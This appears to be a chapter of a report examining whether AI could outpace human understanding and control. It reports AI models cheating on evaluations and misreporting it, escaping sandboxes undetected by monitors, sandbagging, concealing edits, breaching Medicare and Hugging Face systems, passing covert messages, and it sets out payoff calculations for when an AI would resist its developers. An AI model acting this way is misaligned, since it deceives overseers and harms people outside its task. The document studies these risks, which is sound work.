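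Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024), in *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, propose that as AI systems become more complex, their performance may stall or turn erratic rather than suddenly improve. They start from the hypothesis that brains work best on the border between order and chaos, and suggest that AI systems could be pushed past that border. Their simulation represents an AI system as two to 20 test scores. Each score starts between 0 and 0.7 and tends to rise by small random amounts. Once the average passes 0.8, a different rule makes the scores swing up and down at random.

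The simulated systems become erratic above 0.8 because Susnjak and colleagues wrote that into the rule, much as Zeeman's model of the dog assumed the jump it was meant to explain. They acknowledge that 0.8 is arbitrary. They developed a method for detecting the change, but tested it on simulated data that already contained the change.

In the version published in 2026, Susnjak and colleagues connect the idea to the "jagged" abilities of language models, which do well on some tasks and badly on others that look no harder. Abilities can be uneven without being unstable, and recent scores show little sign of instability. OpenAI's leading models have stayed between 97% and 99% on ARC-AGI-1 since July, while their scores on ARC-AGI-2 have kept rising. But test scores are a poor measure of complexity, since even a pocket calculator would get full marks in arithmetic. These results therefore do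 not rule out a limit at some higher level of complexity.

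## When people could no longer understand or predict AI systems

AISI's wrong forecast about Zero Energy concerned one test and one year. Vinge (1993) made a much broader claim about prediction in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly afterwards. He thought no existing model of reality was good enough to predict events beyond that point.

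According to ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are*, Vinge compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the edge of a black hole, a boundary beyond which the old rules no longer apply. He also said its technology would be as unknowable to people as human civilisation is to a goldfish. But both comparisons allow for some foresight. Astronomers can work out a black hole's mass from the stars that circle it, even though they can't see past its edge. A goldfish can learn when to expect food without knowing why its owner goes to work.

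Vinge also wrote that people are "the initiators" and can set the starting conditions so that things go less badly. That advice makes sense only if people can partly foresee the effects of different starting conditions.

### What a weaker chess player can foresee

People who call an AI system unpredictable may mean that they cannot predict its next action, or that they cannot predict the eventual outcome. They may also mean that they do not understand why it acts as it does, or that they cannot check whether its results are right.

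In chess, a person can have some of these four abilities without the others. Suppose a club player watches the world champion play another member of the club, rated 1,200 Elo points lower. The champion's odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, so the spectator can predict the winner with near certainty. But the spectator cannreliably predict the champion's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the champion. The spectator may not understand a sacrifice until ten moves later, or until the champion explains it after the game. If the champion announces a forced checkmate in two moves, the spectator can check the claim by going through every possible reply, but if the champion says that a quiet move is the best one available, the spectator mostly has to trust that.

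Vinge's claim is therefore most convincing for individual actions. It is weaker for outcomes, but only when people know what the stronger side is trying to do. Everyone in the club knows the champion wants to win and what counts as winning. If a bookmaker had secretly paid the champion to lose, the spectator would mispredict the result as well as the moves. AI developers try to give a system its goals through training, but they cannot be sure which goals it has learned.

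### A theorem about every program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) uses the theory of computation to argue that nobody could guarantee that a superintelligence would be harmless. The argument builds on Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that ran the procedure on itself and then did the opposite of what was predicted, making the prediction wrong.

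No procedure can always tell whether a program would harm people. Suppose one could, and take any program that does no harm while it runs. Add a last step that opens the gates of a dam above a town. The new program does harm if and only if the original one stops, so checking the new program for harm would also show whether the original stops. Turing showed that no procedure can determine this for every program.

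Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. To contain it strictly, people would have to simulate it first, which the researchers consider infeasible in practice as well as in theory. Real computers have limited memory, so in principle one could check every possible state. But a memory of just 300 bits has more possible states than the visible universe has atoms.

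The theorem rules out a procedure that classifies every program correctly, but still allows one that answers "harmless", "harmful" or "don't know" and is never wrong when it gives either of the first two answers. People could run only the programs it labels harmless, though they would also reject some harmless ones.

They can also write programs that are easier to analyse. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI that converted zlib, a file compression library, into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The AI then proved that the converted code was correct for every possible input. This did not require testing every input or having a procedure that works for all programs.

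This is a good reply to the theorem, but it does not show how to make a superintelligence safe. A compression program is correct if unpacking a compressed file gives back the original, but harm has no such exact definition. Training also does not arrange a language model's weights in a way that makes proofs easy.

The theorem does not involve a critical level of intelligence either. A related result from 1953 shows that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print the letter q. These limits already applied to the software of the 1960s, so they cannot mark a point at which people stop being able to understand AI.

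### Proofs that a computer checked first

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, explain that people have to trust the kernel but not the proof, so a proof can come from a professor or a chatbot. This helps with the "trust bottleneck" described in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), which is that no researcher can personally verify every result.

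In autumn 2026, the proof checker Lean confirmed some AI proofs before anyone understood them. One disproved the *exponential time hypothesis*, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n on-off switches and a list of rules, each involving at most three switches, and the aim is to find a setting that satisfies every rule. Anyone can check a proposed setting by going down the list, but finding one is much harder. According to the hypothesis, every method needs a time that, in the worst cases, grows at least as fast as cⁿ, for some fixed c above 1.

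Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October and that Lean confirmed the proof the next day. An Anthropic model found a very similar proof, also on 16 October. Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that three researchers spent ten days making OpenAI's proof more readable. When the companies published on 26 October, no person had yet fully analysed the material.

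People then caught up quickly. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A finished proof does not change while hundreds of people study it, and following an argument is usually easier than finding one.

Understanding how the model found the proof is a separate problem. Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the hypothesis, would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking. He says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that the thought process is often more valuable than the solution. In the same interview, Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, describes feeling vindicated after years of publicly doubting the hypothesis. Like the spectator at the chess club, Williams had foreseen the outcome but could not produce the proof.

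A large number of results may be a bigger problem than one difficult proof. OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October. If each needed ten days' work from a team of three, one team would take about 20 years to make them all readable. Many teams could share the work, or AI could write the explanations, but people would then have to check the explanations too. Only about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

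Even with a Lean proof, people must check that the statement proved matches the claim in the paper, as the computer scientist Stefan Szeider points out in Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof establishes a somewhat weaker speed limit than the paper, though still enough to disprove the exponential time hypothesis. One of Williams's first questions to OpenAI was whether the discovery would break any encryption, a question that the Lean proof could not settle. The company had looked into this and was reasonably sure that it would not.

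### Results that no computer can certify

Nobody can state claims such as "this reform will reduce poverty" or "this AI system is safe to release" as exactly as mathematicians can state a theorem. Testing such claims takes real-world evidence, which may arrive slowly and support several explanations. As a result, an AI system that companies train to produce convincing results may learn to produce results that only look right.

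Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes AISI's tests of five leading models, with 475 runs each. All five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or working around network restrictions. When asked afterwards, the models admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI warns that successful cheating is especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, such as in AI safety research. Stronger models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, so AISI attributes the behaviour more to training than to ability.

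### Models that are harder to read

A second AI system can monitor a model's written reasoning and actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take the student six minutes, according to the article. When a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, a monitor has less to read.

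AISI also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

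In another test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation. The figure covers only tests, and it would be less worrying if the model did this just as often during ordinary work. OpenAI has published figures for both settings for six of its own models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable real ones. So the models could often distinguish tests from real use, though far from perfectly.

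Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models all did worse on a test of whether they respected warnings than in similar real situations, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual fear, that a model will behave well only when it suspects a test. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than knowing that it was one. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when a model guessed the purpose correctly, but 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

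Hsu and Arnesen checked this with an experiment. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose shifted their scores substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones. Still, the study shows that researchers can measure how badly a test predicts real behaviour if they have records of real use.

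A model might also hide dangerous skills by deliberately doing badly on a test for them, a concern at Anthropic that Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. More realistic tests would help, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that newer models spot artificial situations more easily, so a test that seems realistic to one generation may not seem so to the next.

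The trend does not always run in one direction. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of tests than Sonnet 4.5. But it may have been just as able to recognise a test, even if it didn't say so.

### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* research studies a model's internal workings, so it does not rely on what the model writes. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Mythos Preview that inserted code to give itself permission to edit a file. The model then removed the code and described the removal as innocent tidying. Anthropic's tool for translating the model's internal activity into words produced "cleanup to avoid detection".

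Such tools can also pick up a model's unexpressed suspicion that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of this suspicion influencing a specific choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic did not report whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse. The translations can also be wrong, and nothing like Lean exists to check them.

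It can be difficult to understand why a model did something, even after the event. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often concluded, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The investigators learned more from the simulations about what the model was likely to do than about why.

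That may be enough for some purposes. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that a model's written reasoning need not faithfully describe how it reached a decision. Monitors mostly need to identify particular things, such as whether an action will cause harm.

### A threshold, or a decline that people can reverse

None of this evidence shows a level of ability above which human understanding collapses. The rise from six-minute to 40-minute problems is steep, but it concerns only one skill, and people can still learn a lot from what models do write. In mathematics, people can now check more than before, and they understood an important AI proof within days. Their understanding of AI systems' behaviour has declined more clearly, and AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

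Developers could probably reverse some of the decline. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed about how far models would come to reason in hidden ways or use concepts that people lack. Training models to be easier to oversee might offset some of the losses. However, *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that competition may push companies towards designs without readable reasoning. That could suddenly make models much harder to understand, but the cause would be a large design change rather than a small change that crossed a critical threshold. A company could go back to the old design if it were willing to accept a weaker product.

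A threshold in understanding would be more plausible if losing some understanding caused people to lose more. IAPS reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the software used in their own evaluations. As models become harder to understand, developers may rely more on AI to test and explain them. People would then find it harder to notice mistakes in those explanations, and developers could come to depend on AI even more. Nobody has measured how strong this loop is. In mathematics, Lean limits it because its kernel lets people check proofs without trusting an AI.

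## How control could be lost suddenly

Fermi's team controlled the first atomic pile by watching the instruments, deciding when to stop, and keeping safety rods ready. The pile's power doubled about once a minute, so a two-second delay in shutting it down would have let the power rise by only about 2%. If the power had doubled every 0.2 seconds, the same delay would have let it rise a thousandfold.

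People control AI through a similar loop, in which they notice that something is wrong, decide what to do, and act while action still works. They can do this without fully understanding the system. But if the system behaves well until it is strong enough to resist, they will see nothing wrong until it is too late to act. They also lose control if the system becomes too powerful for them to stop, or if events move faster than they can respond.

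### When good behaviour stops paying

Suppose an AI system has aims that differ from its developers'. Complying gets it 0.2 of what it wants, successful resistance gets it 1, and failed resistance gets it 0 because the developers shut it down. If p is its chance of success, resisting is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so resisting pays once p exceeds 20%. If p starts at zero and rises by two percentage points a month, the system complies for ten months and resists in the eleventh. Its ability never jumps. For those ten months, a system with exactly the aims its developers wanted would have behaved the same way.

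Bostrom called this change the *treacherous turn*. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines years in which smarter driverless cars crash less and smarter weapons kill fewer bystanders. People conclude that AI gets safer as it gets smarter, which is correct until an AI becomes strong enough to defeat humans and the conclusion becomes disastrously wrong.

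An AI that turns against its developers need not have been pretending beforehand, as Carlsmith points out in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it can do this only by being useful, but then it becomes intelligent enough to work out that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier.

The 20% threshold depends on the values assigned to the three outcomes. If complying is worth c, successful resistance s and failed resistance f, resisting has a higher expected value than complying when its probability of success, p, exceeds (c − f)/(s − f).

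| Change to the example | Resisting pays when the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Complying is worth 0.5 | 50% |
| Failure is worth −1 | 60% |
| Success is worth only 0.5, because the system dislikes what it would have to do | 40% |
| Failure goes unnoticed, so it is worth as much as complying | 0% |

In his essays on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith recommends working on all of these at once. Societies prevent theft both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong, and few people would be trustworthy if either were missing. Noticing matters so much because, as the last row of the table shows, a system that can fail without consequences has a reason to try, however small its chances.

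*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) adds time to the calculation. An AI earns one unit of reward per step and has a 1% chance of being shut down at each step unless it breaks free. If it values each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's, complying is worth about 50 units and breaking free is worth 99, minus any penalty for the attempt. Breaking free is therefore the better choice if the penalty is less than about 49 units. If the AI values each step's reward at only 90% of the previous step's, complying is worth 9.2 units and breaking free 9, so complying is better even if there is no penalty.

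Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, the far-sighted AI would need a 51% chance of success, even with no other penalty. Raising the risk of shutdown to 10% per step would lower that figure to 9%, because complying would then be worth much less. So threatening to shut down a system that is behaving well can give it more reason to resist.

### What the argument assumes

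The argument applies only to a system that plans ahead and cares about results far enough in the future for power to be useful. Many jobs do not require such a system. An AI with ten minutes to finish some code has no time to acquire power and then use it, as Carlsmith notes. But companies will also want AI that can help a business grow over five years, and training might produce long-term aims that nobody intended.

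It also assumes that power would serve those aims. Supporters of this view call power a *convergent instrumental goal*, meaning one that helps with most other goals. The philosophers Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad dispute this, and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* criticises the mathematical results offered in support. Tarsney (2025) takes a position in between in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Without knowing an agent's goals, people often can't say which of two options gives it more power. A hospital, for example, is more useful than a bank for some goals and less useful for others. The prediction that an agent will seek power works better if the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with nearly any goal. If Tarsney is right, the assumption is stronger for the systems that people fear than for today's systems.

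Another assumption is that the system's aims differ from its developers'. Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether giving AI the right aims will be hard. A system could also have somewhat wrong aims and still object to deceiving or harming people, which would make success worth less to it.

The system must also estimate its chance of success accurately. One that has a 5% chance but estimates 25% will resist too early, probably fail, and reveal its goals to its developers. If there are many different systems, the most overconfident one would probably act first and alert developers to the others. Copies of one model offer less protection because they are likely to make similar estimates and therefore wait for a similar length of time.

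Finally, a system with bad aims has to hide them from when it first has them until it can win. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who reviewed Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), expected a "sordid stumble" instead, in which an AI shows its bad values before it can conceal them well. A little experimental evidence supports this. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to produce a treacherous turn by training agents in simple simulated worlds where turning on an observer would benefit them. None of the agents learned to do it by themselves, though the researchers could easily build the behaviour in. These agents were far simpler than a modern language model, so their failure to discover the strategy is weak evidence about a system that could read about it.

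### A lead that nobody can answer

Most of these objections are much weaker if the system is almost certain to win. Bostrom calls this position a *decisive strategic advantage*, an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. When p is close to 1, the value of failure hardly matters, so the system resists if success is worth even slightly more to it than complying. Carlsmith adds that moral inhibitions would matter less, because a system with many ways to win could probably find one it did not object to.

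A modest lead in time could become a very large lead in capability. Suppose two AI projects follow the same path six months apart, and each project's AI doubles in capability every six months. The leader's AI is then always twice as capable as its rival's. But if progress speeds up to one doubling a month once a project reaches a certain level, the leader's AI will double six times before the rival reaches that level. It will then be 64 times as capable as the rival's, even though the rival is still six months behind.

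As an AI's lead over people grows, their threats against it also weaken. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, assumes that the damage people can do to an AI shrinks relative to its output. If people can destroy 10 units of output, an AI producing 20 units could lose half its output, but one producing 2,000 could lose only 0.5%. Mohseni cites Matthew Barnett's opposing view that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them.

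The 64-fold lead in this example is in software. It would not bring 64 times as many factories or aircraft, or by itself disable a rival's nuclear weapons. The rival might also copy or steal the leader's methods. If it did so within a month, the lead would never exceed a factor of two.

Carlsmith thinks a decisive advantage is plausible, but far from certain, if progress is extremely fast. The first superintelligence would appear in a world that already contained many slightly weaker AI systems. Some would work for rivals, and others for the company that built the superintelligence, improving the company's security and watching the new system. It isn't clear that one superintelligence could beat a very large number of fast systems that were only somewhat better than people.

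Several AI systems of similar strength might keep each other in check, much as countries do, but people would depend on those systems staying on their side. Carlsmith warns that the systems could act together against people, or that each could stop following instructions for its own reasons. If each stopped separately, they might still check one another, but no longer for people's benefit.

The number of AI systems could also have a critical threshold. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models AI agents that try to gain computing resources and use them to run more agents. If each agent works alone, whether the population grows or shrinks depends only on how capable the agents are. If they collaborate, larger groups succeed more often, so above a critical number the population can grow without limit. Suppose, for example, that success lets each agent add two more, and that people remove a tenth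 of the agents between attempts. The population grows if the chance of success is above about 5.6%. If a group of ten has a 3% chance and a group of a hundred has an 8% chance, the smaller group will die out and the larger one will multiply, even though the agents in both are equally capable.

### From June to September

A dangerous system doesn't need patience or a decisive lead if people respond too slowly. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

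| Event | Date | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team has the breach on record | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff find the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 88 |
| The government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

Noticing the Medicare breach took the longest, and it depended on luck. OpenAI agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI learned of that attack only when Hugging Face told it weeks later (Martin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*). OpenAI reviewed its earlier training and testing only after that, and found the Medicare breach (IT-Online, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). The Australian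 government's systems had not detected it either. Investigators would look into why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

OpenAI then waited another 29 days before warning anyone in Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The warning went to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

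A government that learns about an AI model's behaviour 83 days late may already be dealing with the next model. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol. Laws take longer to introduce than new models, and Australia's government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

Some development cycles are much shorter. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent months cutting the time needed to train a small chatbot to just over two hours. An AI agent then cut it to one hour and 39 minutes within a week, without his help. The largest models cannot improve at that pace because training them takes scarce chips that companies also need to serve paying customers.

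If AI ability doubles once a year and institutions take a year to respond, they always face systems twice as able as the ones they prepared for. If ability doubles every four months, the systems are eight times as able. Institutions can fall behind by either amount without losing control, as long as the harm done in the meantime is repairable. They pass a point of no return, as in rate-induced tipping, if a system can do enough damage within one response time to stop people from responding at all.

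The Medicare breach was far from that point. The portal held national statistics and no individual medical records, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached any patient's data. Australia investigated, and in October an OpenAI executive apologised to lawmakers, so the loop worked, though slowly.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) lists six other cases that OpenAI disclosed in September. During training, many copies of one model left themselves notes to conceal mistakes from users. Another model wrote 27 notes instructing itself to ignore its normal constraints. One read, in part, "You do not answer to corporations or governments". In two cases, AI agents found unapproved ways to pass each other messages or files.

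In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, it rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that models from Anthropic and Google had also got into other organisations' systems without permission.

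These cases are good evidence that AI systems sometimes do what their developers don't want, and that some conceal it, but they are weak evidence that AI systems seek power. The agents were looking up health spending, a county's earnings figures or the sizes of lakes, and they broke rules to finish the job. They also didn't wait until they were likely to succeed. The agent that turned to Medicare's portal had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. No alarm stopped it, so failing had no penalty, as in the last row of the payoff table.

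This behaviour looks much more like Goertzel's stumble than Bostrom's turn. That is somewhat reassuring, because developers can study and correct what they catch. But the list contains only behaviour that people caught, so it would not include a system that was successfully waiting for a better opportunity.

The cases also can't show how common misconduct is. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and test runs, so the known cases are a tiny share. When OpenAI published the six cases in September, it cautioned that they do not reflect how often its models misbehave, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The list is also incomplete, and OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Reuters reported that company officials chose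 not to disclose one case they knew about, in which agents had taken over a disused German wiki. OpenAI said the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

Scribner reports that some people in the industry blame the companies more than the technology. The Medicare agent ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so better precautions might have stopped it, and similar accidents look preventable. It is unclear whether the same precautions would work on a much more capable system.

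### Whether there would be a second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that people would get only one try at controlling a superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide the future into the time before an AI could kill everyone if it tried and the time after. Methods for controlling AI have to work in the second period, but developers can test them only in the first. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach once it has left. Engineers have lost probes this way and then built better ones, but nobody would be left to try again if people lost control of a superintelligence.

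This conclusion depends on both a treacherous turn and a decisive advantage. Without a treacherous turn, systems would behave much the same after crossing the threshold as before, so earlier tests would be a good guide. If no system could defeat everyone else, the first serious failure might be terrible but local, and people could try again. Yudkowsky and Soares expect both conditions to hold, so they want governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

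Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that AI will cross a single critical threshold. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people rebuilt factories, offices and laws around them. They distinguish what an AI can do from the power it has, which depends largely on what people let it control. They argue that a company would not put an AI in charge of anything important until it had done well at lesser tasks, and that a system that pursued its goals recklessly would fail long before then.

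Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well for a clumsy system but less well for the treacherous turn, in which the system does well at less important work because it is waiting. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. The 2026 cases give this view some support, since OpenAI found and could read notes about hiding mistakes.

The Medicare breach is harder to fit into their account. Much of their confidence comes from how slowly hospitals, banks and governments adopt new technology, which leaves time to find faults. But no one in Australia had adopted this agent. It was an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and it reached a government computer from inside a test.

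## How control could be lost gradually, and what would make it permanent

Narayanan and Kapoor find the slow adoption of AI reassuring. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control through adoption itself, even if AI never improved suddenly and no system resisted its developers.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems depend on human work. A café sells coffee that people like because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their labour. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of the US economy for more than a century. If AI did the work more cheaply, that money would go to whoever owned the AI, and businesses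 would have less reason to make what everyone else wants.

Culture depends on people too. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits the damage it can do. If AI systems created and spread ideas by themselves, a ruinous ideology could survive without healthy followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example of an idea that spreads well through machines. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a moody, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

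Humanity could lose control gradually without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people involved in every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that does so may fall behind its rivals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise describes this loss as a build-up of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational.

### A state that stops needing its citizens

Governments have long needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues think this is largely why states came to provide schools and extend political rights.

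Suppose a country spends $5 billion a year on schools, and better-educated workers pay $8 billion more in tax as a result. Even a dictator would fund these schools. Now suppose AI takes over most paid work and the extra tax falls to $2 billion. The government may be richer than ever from taxing AI companies, so it can still afford the schools, but they now cost it a net $3 billion a year and it needs some other reason to pay for them.

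Countries that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call *rentier states*, are the nearest existing example. Their governments have less need to tax people, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. The money also lets rulers buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

Even totalitarian governments have needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Automated forces would remove that check, and AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that commanders might automate anyway because turning down a faster and cheaper system could look irresponsible. Yet human judgement has mattered a great deal in the nuclear age. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. The paper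 suggests that each country might insist that its *adversaries* keep people in control of their weapons.

The last link is the law, which politicians might ask AI to draft and citizens might need AI to understand. Elections could continue on schedule, but a government that ignored the results would no longer risk losing its revenue or its army.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing the AI companies to pay everyone an income would shift the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens who used to fund the government would then depend on it for money.

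It is hard to say how much of a state's good behaviour comes from needing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this dependence because nobody has seen a society without it, but for the same reason nobody has been able to test their claim. Some cases count against it. Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, although it kept taxing wages. Governments also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom neither work nor fight, although they do vote.

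### People who push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this argument contains only reinforcing feedback. It describes society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition, whereas disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked revolts. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. A loss of influence in one country also need not spread everywhere, because governments treat AI differently. The European Union regulates it more strictly than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls how companies use it.

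Jedlička adds that people may react before the technology arrives. If enough of them expect superintelligence to take over, they may elect governments that stop it, which would make the prediction false. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

These are good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but the Luddites' resistance did not stop the machines. Strikes also work because employers need workers, and automation reduces that need. A strike by half of a company's staff can close it today, but might go unnoticed if AI did 95% of the work. People would therefore lose the power to object as their reasons to object grew. Jedlička also warns that although societies have escaped technological traps so far, there is no guarantee that they would do so with AI.

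People may also like what is happening to them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Even the most common severe case, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk got better ratings than average. Such conversations also became more common in that set between late 2024 and late 2025, perhaps only because different people were giving feedback. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

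This study concerns individuals using one company's chatbot, so it can't show whether citizens are losing influence over governments. But it suggests that customer satisfaction would be a poor way to detect a loss of control.

### A threshold in society

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to disaster. In a *decisive* catastrophe, a superintelligence abruptly wipes out humanity or ruins its prospects. In an *accumulative* one, smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

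Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people trust one another too little to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

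This account still has a threshold, but in society rather than in the AI. As in the fold equation, the more pressure the system is under, the smaller the push needed to tip it. A country with savings, spare generators and trusted news might get through a blackout that would break a weaker country. The collapse could come in a year when AI had not improved at all, so anyone watching only its abilities would miss the danger.

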